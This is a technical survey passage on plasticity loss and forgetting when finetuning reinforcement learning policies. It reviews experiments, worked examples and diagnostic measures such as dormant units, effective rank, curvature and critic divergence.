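Suppose a robot can already navigate the far half of a maze and has to learn the near half. Every attempt begins in the near half, so at first all its training data come from there. Training on these data changes weights that the policy also uses in the far half, and by the time the robot gets there it may no longer be able to find the way out.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) calls the two parts of the state space CLOSE and FAR. CLOSE states are easy to reach from the start, and the agent must pass through them to reach FAR states. The paper describes two ways the problem arises. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy is good in FAR but has never learned CLOSE. In an imperfect cloning gap, the pretrained policy is a copy of one that was good everywhere,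 but small errors in the copy keep it from reaching FAR often enough to practise there.

In one of their toy examples, an agent walks right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and moves right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $o$ is the observation and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that $c = 0.1$ and that training only on the way back, starting from zero weights, gives $w = -0.4$ and $b = -4$. The agent then moves right only 2% of the time on the way back, as it should, but also only 2% of the time on the way out, because $b$ has the same effect in both directions.

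Finetuning on the way out mostly raises $b$. Once it reaches $w = -1$ and $b = 2$, the agent moves right 89% of the time on the way out, but also 87% of the time on the way back, so it has lost the skill it started with before it could practise it. With a larger $c$, the two directions look more different, finetuning mostly changes $w$ instead, and the conflict largely disappears.

Wołczyk and colleagues found the same problem in much larger tasks. In NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, they started with a policy trained to imitate a rule-based program on 115 billion recorded steps. The policy scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. They finetuned it with a version of PPO and compared three ways of preserving what it had learned.

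| Method | What it adds to training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Nothing | 776 |
| Plain finetuning | Nothing | 647 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | A penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old policy | 3,976 |
| Behavioural cloning | A penalty for departing from known good behaviour in stored states | 7,610 |
| Kickstarting | A penalty for departing from the old policy in the states the agent now visits | 10,588 |

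The protected runs also omitted PPO's usual bonus for random actions, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference. Still, with plain finetuning the policy lost nearly everything it had learned.

In a robot task with four stages, the pretrained policy could already do the last two. Its success on them fell to zero while it was learning the first two, and plain finetuning ended up no better than training from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy pretrained from Room 7 onward got worse at that room before it learned to reach it. It reached the room after about 20 million steps and its performance there improved, but never returned to its original level.

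The most direct test changed only the order of the robot's stages. When the familiar stages came first, the robot practised them from the beginning, and plain finetuning matched or slightly outperformed the protected methods. Another experiment used the same two tasks for CLOSE and FAR but shifted the observations in CLOSE by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, a shift of 0.1 caused some, and a shift of 1 made the robot forget the FAR tasks completely.

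The right protection depends on where the old policy is reliable. Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where the old policy was decent everywhere. It failed completely in the other two environments because it made the agent imitate the old policy in CLOSE states, which that policy had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem by using states stored from pretraining. In the robot task, just 100 stored samples preserved much of the benefit, though performance dropped more at first. Off-policy methods can also keep old experience in the replay buffer, the store of past moves they learn from.

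Forgetting alone better explains why a finetuned policy loses its head start than why it ends up far below a policy trained from scratch. The four-stage robot fell back to about the level of training from scratch, and the NetHack policy ended only a little below that level. In Ahn and colleagues' experiment, the network had never learned push-wall, so it had no such skill to forget. Protecting old behaviour might even have worsened performance there, and ClonEx's results on the Hard sequence show that such protection does not eliminate negative transfer.

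To check for forgetting, an experimenter can start test attempts directly in FAR states at regular intervals during finetuning. Wołczyk and colleagues did this in NetHack by loading saved games at deeper levels. The characteristic sign of forgetting is a fall in performance on these tests before the agent has begun to reach FAR states in training.

### Too little exploration

Resetting the spread $\sigma$ of a policy's actions can restore learning without any change to the other weights, as the locked-joint experiment by Grieco and colleagues showed. Their study also explains how a small $\sigma$ can make a healthy network look rigid. (This $\sigma$ is the width of a bell curve and has nothing to do with the logistic function above.) For a single action $a$ drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$,

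$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{terms without } \mu.$$

The gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Since $a$ typically lies about $\sigma$ away from $\mu$, the gradient is about $1/\sigma$ in size. The curvature has size $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times larger and curvature a hundred times larger. Plain gradient descent tends to become unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a rate that was safe at the start can become far too high.

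Grieco and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for PPO's objective, assuming that certain averages are bounded. They also prove that curvature concentrates in a limited number of directions as $\sigma$ approaches zero. To check these predictions, they trained a simulated arm and reset $\sigma$ every 500 iterations. Gradient size grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$, and curvature grew at about $1/\sigma^2$. Other researchers have proposed large gradients, sharp curvature and low-rank curvature as causes of plasticity loss. In this setting, reducing $\sigma$, the single number that controls exploration, can produce all three.

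They then returned to the benchmark in which a four-legged robot walks on ground with changing friction. A penalty on large weights had prevented PPO from collapsing there, but it had also kept $\sigma$ from shrinking. They trained PPO without the penalty and made $\sigma$ change over training as it had in the penalised runs. The rewards were comparable to those of the penalised runs, which suggests the penalty had helped mainly by keeping exploration wide.

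In another experiment, they let $\sigma$ shrink as in ordinary PPO but reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$. This prevented the collapse, but rewards levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Smaller updates therefore kept training stable without restoring the ability to adapt. The robot may have explored too little, or the learning rate may have become too small for it to learn much.

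Most of Grieco and colleagues' evidence comes from this one benchmark, which is not enough to support their conclusion that the spread alone can fully explain why many remedies for plasticity loss work. The agents in Juliani and Ash's mazes chose between discrete moves, so they had no $\sigma$ to shrink. Ahn and colleagues used PPO with continuous actions on Meta-World, but they never let $\sigma$ fall below 0.5, so a collapse in exploration probably doesn't explain those failures.

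When $\sigma$ has shrunk, the obvious test is to reset it to its initial value without changing the weights. If learning resumes, the network was still trainable. A larger $\sigma$ both brings new experience and makes the gradients smaller, so the test does not show how much each contributed. For discrete actions, a temporary entropy bonus serves the same purpose.

### Wrong value estimates

A policy can also stall because its critic's value estimates are wrong. A critic learns partly from its own predictions, so overestimating the value of one situation also raises its estimates for the situations that lead there, and repeated updates can make the error grow without limit. This is especially likely when training moves from a fixed dataset to live interaction, because the policy starts trying actions that the dataset did not cover.

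Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that finetuning should protect the better of two starting assets, the pretrained policy or the dataset. They compare the policy's return with the average return in the dataset and distinguish three regimes:

- **Superior:** the policy is clearly better than the data, so finetuning should stay close to the policy.
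- **Comparable:** the two are about equally good, so it should matter little which one finetuning protects.
- **Inferior:** the policy is clearly worse than the data, so finetuning should keep replaying the data.

A policy can perform much worse than the demonstrations it was pretrained on. In one hand-manipulation task, all 36 recorded demonstrations succeeded, but policies pretrained on them succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. A network that started from random weights and replayed the demonstrations did far better than a pretrained policy that no longer used them. This is weak evidence about the effect of the pretrained weights, because only the new network replayed the demonstrations. For a fair comparison, the network trained from scratch needs the same data as the finetuned policy.

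Li and colleagues tested their account on 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method. The results matched their predictions in 45 cases and were the opposite in 3. The predictions were correct in 24 of 32 superior cases and 19 of 23 inferior ones, but in only 2 of 8 comparable ones, where small differences in settings could decide the outcome.

Errors in the critics may explain why finetuning stalls. In a representative inferior case, the critic's squared prediction error on the old data rose above 1,000 within 100,000 steps of finetuning without that data, and its estimates diverged. In a superior case, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. Replaying the old data kept the critic stable, but it also gave the policy good examples to learn from, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's role.

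The study also uses "plasticity" to mean the gap between a run's best and worst returns, so a policy whose return falls to zero and then recovers scores highly. In the superior regime, full resets combined with data replay had the highest score after 500,000 steps (1.01), but improved on the starting performance by less than a gentler method did (0.40 against 0.47). These scores therefore can't replace a comparison with a fresh start.

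Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured critic errors and trainability side by side. They trained SAC from scratch on three simulated walking and running tasks, with random noise added to the observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they gave the network a small supervised task during training. For each input $x$, the target was the network's current output plus a random offset between −1 and 1:

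$$y = f_\theta(x) + \sin(\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 2\pi).$$

Plasticity is the share of the initial error that a fixed number of training steps removes:

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

The squared offsets average 0.5, so the initial error is always close to 0.5, however large the critic's estimates have become. If training reduces the error to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The consistent initial error makes results from different stages of training easier to compare than with Lyle and colleagues' earlier version, whose targets follow the network's current outputs less closely.

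In four-legged running, most agents that did no better than random had lost nearly all plasticity. With strong observation noise, the largest value estimates of ordinary SAC also grew dramatically, and training did not recover. But in two-legged running, the easiest task, noise left critics more plastic on average, and plasticity was weakly negatively correlated with the final score. In humanoid walking, some agents failed even though they had lost little plasticity and their value estimates had not exploded. A low score on the supervised task is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for poor performance.

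Periodic resets of all the networks helped on the two harder tasks, and their overall advantage grew with observation noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made results worse at every level of observation noise. These comparisons used five seeds. They are only indirect evidence about finetuning, because none of the agents moved to a second context.

Diverging estimates can themselves damage plasticity, because fitting very large targets changes the weights drastically. The order of events helps to separate cause from effect. If the estimates explode first and the score on the supervised task falls afterwards, the critic's instability probably came first. A simple calculation shows when estimates have become impossible. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. (SAC's bonus for randomness raises this limit somewhat.)

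### Tests that change one thing at a time

Replacing only the critic tests whether its estimates are causing the stall. A new critic's estimates are poor at first, so the policy should stay frozen until they settle. Wołczyk and colleagues did something similar in NetHack. Their policy had been trained by imitation and had no critic, so they trained a value output for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. If the policy and critic share hidden layers, as they did there, replacing only the output layer leaves most of the old critic in place.

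To separate the effect of a pretrained policy's weights from the effect of its behaviour, an experimenter can train a randomly initialised network to match the policy's action probabilities, then finetune both networks with identical new critics. Before finetuning, both should earn the same return and spread their actions equally widely. The test is still imperfect because small copying errors can change which states the agent reaches, and the copying is itself training that may reduce the new network's plasticity.

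| What to change | What to keep | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| The second task, for others of similar difficulty | Pretrained weights, algorithm and budget | Failure on only some tasks suggests negative transfer; failure on all suggests a general loss |
| The training signal, for random supervised targets | A copy of the network and a fixed set of inputs | A worse fit than a new network's means the weights have become harder to train |
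| The critic, for a new one | Policy weights and action spread | Recovery points to the old critic |
| The network, for a new one with the same behaviour | Starting behaviour, critic and action spread | If only the copy learns, the old weights were at fault; if both stall, suspect the behaviour or the task |
| The action spread, back to its initial value | All other weights | Recovery points to a lack of exploration or to unstable gradients |
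| The starting point of test attempts, to later states | The policy at each stage of finetuning | A decline before the agent reaches those states in training indicates forgetting |

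## Measuring how rigid the network has become

A test on random targets can show that a network's weights have become harder to train, but not what has changed inside the network. To find out, researchers log internal measures such as the number of active units or the size of the weights. Most take little compute, but each detects only some kinds of damage, and several have more than one definition.

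### Choosing the states and the part of the network

Measures of a network's activity depend on the states it receives. A unit that responds to dead ends will be inactive in a maze that has none, even if it works properly. It therefore makes sense to run the finetuned network and a fresh one on the same two fixed samples of states, one from the old contexts and one from the new. Measuring each policy only on the states it visits would mix up differences in the weights with differences in the states.

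*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) counts dead units on a random sample of 2,000 images at the start of each new task. The timing of the count matters. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), the number of dead units in a small network rose sharply just after its training labels changed, so a count taken just before the change would have missed the rise.

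The policy and the critic should be measured separately. If 10% of the policy's units are dormant and 50% of the critic's, a pooled figure of 30% is wrong for both. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents learned control tasks from images, and randomly altering the images during training greatly improved learning. The alterations also raised the share of active units in the critic almost to the level of a new network, but the shares in the policy and the image-processing layers changed in similar ways with or without the alterations.

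A follow-up test used plasticity injection, which adds new trainable weights without changing the network's current outputs. In agents trained on unaltered images for the first million steps, injecting new weights into the critic significantly improved learning, which suggests the critic had become rigid. These agents learned a single task from scratch, so in a finetuned agent the policy could be the rigid part instead.

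Activity can also differ between layers. In an image classifier described in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), the first two layers stayed active over a long series of tasks, while later layers became almost inactive.

### Active and dormant units

Many of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. For a state $x$, the fraction of active units among $N$ units with activations $a_i(x)$ is

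$$\text{FAU}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i(x) > 0],$$

which is then averaged over the sample of states. If four units fire on 100%, 50%, 30% and 0% of states, the average is 0.45. Counting the units that fire at least once gives 0.75 instead, so a log should specify which version it uses.

A fall in this fraction suggests that the network is using less of its capacity. But the average counts a unit that fires on every state as fully active, even though such a unit just computes a linear function of its input. *Load Balancing Neurons* therefore plots the whole distribution of firing rates, which reveals units that always or never fire.

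The dormant-unit score also considers how strongly a unit fires. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each unit's average activation by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |a_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x |a_k(x)|},$$

where $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Average activations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.48 and 0.02 have a mean of 0.5, so the scores are 1.8, 1.2, 0.96 and 0.04. At a threshold of 0.1, one unit in four is dormant. At 0.025, which Sokar and colleagues also use, none is. Because the score is relative, it would not change if every activation in the layer became a hundred times smaller.

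Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units in game-playing agents mostly stayed dormant, and that removing them did not affect the agents' scores. They also trained a network with many dormant units to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. It got worse, while a network with random initial weights steadily improved. The comparison shows a loss of plasticity, but the pretrained network differed from the random one in many other ways, so it does not show that the dormant units caused the loss.

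The score is less reliable in newer architectures. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations!*, point to three causes:

- **Branches:** when a network adds several branches together, the combined activation does not show what each branch contributed.
- **Other activation functions:** a leaky ReLU unit, which lets a fraction of negative inputs through, can have an output near zero and still learn.
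- **Normalisation:** rescaling a layer's activations hides which units were weak.

Liu and colleagues replace the activation in the formula with the size of the loss gradient at that unit. If the same four units have average gradients of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, their new scores are 0.5, 1.5, 0 and 2.0. The third unit, which looked healthy by its activation, receives no learning signal, and the fourth, which looked dormant, receives the most. In a simulated dog-walking task, resetting units by their activations missed many that had low gradients and reset many that had high ones. A weakness of the gradient score is that a unit can also score low because the current task doesn't require it to change.

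### Effective rank

Units can all be active and still be redundant. If four units always give the same output, none of them is dormant, but together they carry only one signal. Effective rank is meant to detect this. The experimenter records a layer's activations on many states as a matrix, with a row for each state and a column for each unit, and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how far the activations extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. A common definition is the smallest number of directions that accounts for 99% of the total:

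$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j} \geq 0.99\right\}.$$

For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, the first accounts for 10/11.1, or 90%, and the first two for 99.1%, so the rank is 2. Other formulas give different answers for the same layer:

| Formula | Result for 10, 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Directions needed for 99% of the sum | 2 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the sum of squares | 1 |
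| $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 1.42 |
| $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 1.01 |

Papers also use different names for the same formula. Klein and colleagues call the first formula "effective rank". *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "stable rank" and uses "effective rank" for the third. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) uses "stable rank" for the fourth. Ranks from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

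A low rank can make it hard for the head to give different outputs for different states. But the rank cannot exceed the number of states in the sample, and a simple task may need only a few directions. Klein and colleagues note that in offline reinforcement learning, the link between rank and performance depends on choices such as the learning rate and activation function. A collapse to a very small rank is a more reliable warning sign than a moderate decline.

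### Weights and gradients

The weight norm, $\|\theta\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$, measures the overall size of the weights, and $\|\theta - \theta_{\text{init}}\|$ measures their distance from the initial weights. If two weights start at 0.3 and −0.4 and end at −0.3 and 0.4, the norm is 0.5 before and after, but the distance is 1.0. Large weights can saturate units and make the loss more sharply curved. A large distance means the network has left the region where initialisation made it easy to train.

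Both numbers also grow during ordinary successful training. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports that a standard network's weight norm rose on all five series of image tasks, although the network lost plasticity on only three of them. Small weights don't guarantee a healthy network either. In one benchmark in *Load Balancing Neurons*, the networks with the most dormant units ended with the smallest weights, because dormant units received no gradient to counteract the penalty on large weights.

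The gradient norm is the size of the gradient, $\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$. A gradient of 0.03 for one weight and −0.04 for another has a norm of 0.05. A small norm can mean that the learning signal no longer reaches the weights, or that the network has already learned the task. The loss helps tell these apart, since a small gradient is worrying only if the loss is still high. A large norm isn't always a good sign, because gradients from different batches of data may point in conflicting directions.

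### Curvature

The Hessian $H = \nabla^2_\theta L(\theta)$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. For example, the loss $L = \frac{1}{2}(100u^2 + v^2)$ has a Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 1. Gradient descent diverges along $u$ unless the learning rate stays below 2/100 = 0.02. At such rates, $v$ shrinks by less than 2% per step and needs at least 35 steps to halve. High curvature in one direction thus slows learning in flatter directions.

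A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers usually estimate its main properties. The result also depends on the loss. To avoid tying it to the current task, Lyle and colleagues use the squared error against the network's own outputs plus random noise, which shows how easily the outputs could change in arbitrary directions. They also compute the cosine between the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ from two inputs:

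$$C_{ij} = \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

If two inputs have error gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the gradients is −0.6, so a small gradient descent step on the first input's error increases the error on the second.

For policies with continuous actions, the log should also include the width of the action distribution. Grieco and colleagues showed that a narrow distribution can raise curvature even if the rest of the network is still trainable.

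### Training a copy on new targets

The most direct measurement is Lyle and colleagues' test of how well a network fits random targets. They paused training every 5,000 steps, trained copies of the network on ten target functions, and then resumed from the original weights. The targets were

$$g(x) = a + \sin\big(10^5 f(x; \omega_0)\big),$$

where $f(x; \omega_0)$ is a network with random weights. The large factor makes the sine swing so quickly that the targets look random. The offset $a$ is the trained network's average output. Without it, a critic whose estimates had risen to around 50 would start far from targets near zero, which would favour a new network.

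Lyle and colleagues subtract the final error from a baseline $b$, which can be set to the variance of these targets, about 0.5. The whole learning curve is useful too. In their example, copies from later in training learned more slowly instead of levelling off early at a high error, which suggests that the loss had become harder to descend rather than that the networks were trapped.

This test takes four times as many updates as training, because it requires ten runs of 2,000 steps for every 5,000 steps of training.

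Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, proposes a cheaper version that needs gradients but no extra training. It feeds the network synthetic inputs, draws labels at random from the network's own predictions, and averages the squared gradient norm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y)\|^2\big].$$

For a classifier with one weight, an input of 1 and a predicted probability $p$, this equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Cheng proves that, for very small steps, this average times the step size is approximately a lower bound on a measure of the variety of predictions a single step can reach. We can learn little about long training runs from this measure, and the bound may be looser for some networks than for others.

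### Do the measures predict later learning?

A measure can track plasticity without affecting it. If dormant units become more common over a training run while the ability to learn declines, the two will be correlated even if both simply result from longer training. Cheng subtracted the overall trend from results for a classifier that learned thousands of two-class image tasks, then checked how well each measure predicted accuracy on the next ten tasks. The correlations were 0.046 for weight norm, 0.073 for distance from the initial weights, 0.034 for dormant units and 0.016 for the ordinary gradient norm. Cheng's own measure had the highest correlation, 0.089, but this explains less than 1% of the remaining variation. Some of that variation is unpredictable because the tasks differ randomly in difficulty.

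Lyle and colleagues tested common explanations for plasticity loss on 128 value-based agents that learned small decision problems built from images. With photographs, agents with larger weights tended to have lost more plasticity, but with handwritten digits the relationship was slightly reversed. The correlations for feature rank and inactive units also changed sign, depending on the reward structure. They conclude that none of these properties is a consistent cause. A property could still have a causal effect that other differences between the problems hide, but none of them can serve as a general measure of plasticity loss. For the same reason, the correlations with dead units and weight size that Juliani and Ash found in PPO may not hold in other settings.

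Testing whether extreme firing rates do harm requires changing the rates themselves. *Load Balancing Neurons* shifts each unit's threshold until the unit fires on about half of its inputs, which improved accuracy on two image benchmarks. This is better evidence of harm than a correlation. However, on one benchmark a network with widely varying firing rates did even better, and forcing its units towards a 50% firing rate lowered its accuracy by about half a percentage point.

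The measures often disagree because they capture different properties. A layer of identical units has a rank of 1 even if none of them are dormant. If 60 of a layer's 100 units are dormant, its rank can still be about 40, provided the others vary independently. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, effective rank clearly separated an untreated network (92) from networks with batch normalisation and a weight penalty (257 to 333) on one benchmark, but did not order the methods consistently on the other. The differences between what the measures capture may also explain the conflicting readings in Ahn and colleagues' robot-arm experiments.

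### Predicting plasticity from the new task

In May 2026, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues asked in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* how well such measures predict a network's improvement on a particular task. They measured this improvement, or gain, as the share of the initial loss that training on the new task removes. Bordne and Biedenkapp used the same calculation with random targets. A network whose loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40 has a gain of 0.2, while one whose loss falls from 0.05 to 0.03 has a gain of 0.4, although the absolute drop is smaller.

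A counterexample proves that a network can have a high rank and still be unable to learn. The network has one hidden layer and $n$ possible inputs. Each of the first $n-2$ inputs activates its own hidden unit, the last two activate none, and all output weights are zero. With 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98. The task is to output 1 for one of the last two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The network already outputs 0 everywhere, so the first 98 inputs give no error. The last two give no gradient because no hidden unit responds to them, so training never changes the network. In a sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights, one training step would, with high probability, remove almost all of the loss.

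Rank fails in this example, but a count of dead units would have revealed the problem. The guarantee for the random network requires a hidden layer whose width grows faster than $n^2$. Only $n-2$ units in the stuck network ever fire, so at that width most of its units are dead.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimization readiness, which uses the new task's labels. If $g$ is the gradient over the whole task and $V$ is the variance of gradients from small batches, then

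$$\text{OR} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{L} \times \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + V}.$$

The first factor is the strength of the gradient relative to the remaining loss, and the second, $R$, is the gradient's reliability. With $\|g\|^2 = 0.04$, $L = 0.5$ and $V = 0.12$, readiness is $0.08 \times 0.25 = 0.02$. If the batches agree more closely, so that $V = 0.01$, readiness rises to 0.064.

They prove that a single step of gradient descent with learning rate $R/(2\beta)$ has an expected gain of at least $\text{OR}/(4\beta)$. The proof assumes that batch gradients are correct on average and that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. With OR = 0.02 and $\beta = 2$, the expected gain is at least 0.25%. ReLU networks generally violate the second assumption. A lower bound also does not guarantee that the network with the higher readiness will improve more, so the measure's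 usefulness has to be judged from the experiments.

Wang and colleagues tested these measures on small networks trained on two long series of tasks. One series was a regression problem with slowly changing inputs, and the other used handwritten digits with the pixels reordered for each task. The team saved the networks every five tasks and checked how often each measure correctly ranked two saved networks by their gain on separate validation tasks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

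| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Effective rank | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Rank of the Hessian (99%) | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Fraction of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

On the digits, networks with more active units usually improved less. When Wang and colleagues tested the digit networks on pictures of clothing, readiness ordered 97.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 96.5% for the squared gradient norm alone. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from measuring the gradient on the new task rather than from the exact formula.

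Networks saved some way into training also improved more readily than networks with random weights, but the gains declined for networks saved later.

All of these tests used supervised learning and at most 100 steps, while finetuning a policy can take millions. The measure should transfer more easily to a critic, which minimises an error, than to a policy. A policy's training objective can be zero or negative, so dividing by it makes no sense. Even for a critic, the targets change during learning, so a gradient measured at the start may soon be out of date.

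### What Plasticine measures

Plasticine, an open-source benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, logs six measures while a reinforcement learning agent trains: the fractions of dormant and active units, two versions of rank, the difference between the weights at two points in training, and the gradient norm. It also includes more than 13 remedies, so users can see which measures each remedy changes.

The experiments cover single Atari games and two sequences of tasks. The Atari agents are trained with C51, a value-based method that predicts a distribution of returns, and the agents in both sequences are trained with PPO. One sequence switches to a new level of a Procgen game every two million steps. In the other, a simulated dog has to stand, walk, run and trot, with a million steps for each task.

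None of the six measures directly tests whether the network can fit new targets, so the user has to add that test. One of Plasticine's remedies can give every layer new random weights at each change of task, which provides a fresh start for comparison if the user also resets the optimiser's averages and the action spread.

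## Why training makes representations hard to change

Researchers spent decades developing ways to choose initial weights that make a network easy to train. Training moves the weights away from those initial values, which can make the network harder to train on new data. There are several possible explanations for this, and more than one can apply to the same network.

### Units that stop responding

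Take a hidden unit that computes $h = \max(0, wx + b)$ from an input $x$, with $w = 2$ and $b = -1$, and passes $h$ on through an outgoing weight $v$. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, the unit fires whenever $x$ exceeds 0.5. Suppose training then changes an earlier layer so that $x$ ranges only from −0.6 to 0.4. The unit now outputs zero in every state, and the gradient for its incoming weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \mathbf{1}[wx + b > 0] \cdot x = 0.$$

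The gradient for $b$ contains the same zero factor, and the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $h$, which is also zero, so none of the unit's weights change. The unit can recover only if an earlier layer happens to move $x$ back above 0.5.

A sudden change of targets can make many ReLU units stop responding at once. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and changed the labels at intervals. With the Adam optimiser at its default settings, training diverged and most of the units stopped responding. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At each step, the first average usually moves 10% of the way towards the current gradient, while the second moves only 0.1% of the way towards its square. Once a network has fitted its labels, both averages are close to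 zero. If the gradient then jumps to 1 and stays there, after ten steps the first average is 0.65 and the second 0.01, so the update is $0.65/\sqrt{0.01} = 6.5$ times the learning rate. If the gradient had been steady all along, the update would equal the learning rate. In the experiment, letting the second average change faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented the collapse.

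Sokar and colleagues tested whether changing inputs or changing targets make units dormant. In a classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training. When they periodically shuffled the labels, the number rose, jumping at each shuffle. They then trained game-playing agents on a fixed dataset, so that the states no longer depended on the agent's behaviour. Dormant units still accumulated, but not when the agents had to fit fixed random targets on the same data. Moving targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs, at least within a single game, where inputs change much less abruptly than they can in a new context. More weight updates per step of experience also produced more dormant units, while replacing ReLU with another activation function reduced their number only slightly.

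### Growing weights

Doubling all the weights that feed a normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged, because the layer rescales its activations. To have the same effect as before, a change to these weights must now be twice as large, which means that the gradient is half as large. Plain gradient descent therefore takes a step half as long, and compared with weights that are twice as long, the step is only a quarter of its former size. For a fully normalised network, the effective learning rate is

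$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD's effective learning rate is 0.1 when the weight norm is 1 and 0.025 when the norm is 2. Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is $\eta/\|\theta\|$, which falls only to 0.05 for a norm of 2.

When the output does not depend on the length of a weight vector, ordinary training makes the vector grow. The gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and a perpendicular step always makes it longer. For example, a step of length 0.1 takes a vector of length 1 to a length of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. Unless something shrinks the weights again, the effective learning rate gradually falls during training.

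*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* connects this to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but works on new ones only after much longer training. The paper conjectures that both grokking and recovery from earlier training require the network to replace features it already has, which takes large enough updates. The first test used a small transformer that learned addition modulo 117 from a fifth of all pairs of numbers. Almost all the networks fitted their training pairs within about a thousand steps. When the experimenters kept rescaling the weights to a roughly constant norm and used a high learning rate, the networks also generalised quickly and consistently. Networks whose weights could grow needed a strong penalty on large weights to do the same. Even after several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for generalisation,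 networks could still generalise if the experimenters raised the rate enough. Large updates were not sufficient when the networks had layer normalisation, where the rescaled networks failed to generalise until the experimenters also shrank the inputs to the attention layer.

The same study repeated Ash and Adams's warm-start experiment, using 10%, 50% or 100% of the photographs in the first stage. When the learning rate was raised again for the second stage and the weight norm was controlled, final accuracy did not depend on the size of the first dataset. When the norm was not controlled, updates of similar size changed the features less, and a gap in accuracy remained.

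Results for Atari agents varied more. With few weight updates per step of experience, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate performed about as well as a single gradual decay. With more updates per step, the cycles improved scores in several games but made training unstable in others. Stopping the cycles after 40 million frames and continuing at a low, constant rate produced large, consistent gains. Each agent learned a single game, so these results don't show that a higher rate would help a policy adapt to a new context.

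If the only problem is a low effective learning rate, the features may still be usable and the steps too small to change them. Raising the learning rate during finetuning is an easy way to test this, but it cannot revive a unit that receives no gradient.

### Rising value targets and shrinking feature diversity

A critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its targets keep changing, and most tend to rise as it learns about rewards. A network can raise all its outputs together by enlarging one feature that every state shares.

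Suppose a layer represents two states as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The head can fit any pair of values in one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. If training adds a shared component of 10, the states become (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The head's squared error then has a curvature of 201 along the shared direction and 1 along the direction that distinguishes the states. Gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 2/201, or about 0.01. At that rate, the error in the difference between the two values takes about 70 steps to halve. With a shared component of 100, a single direction accounts for more than 99% of the sum of the singular values, so the layer's effective rank drops from 2 to 1.

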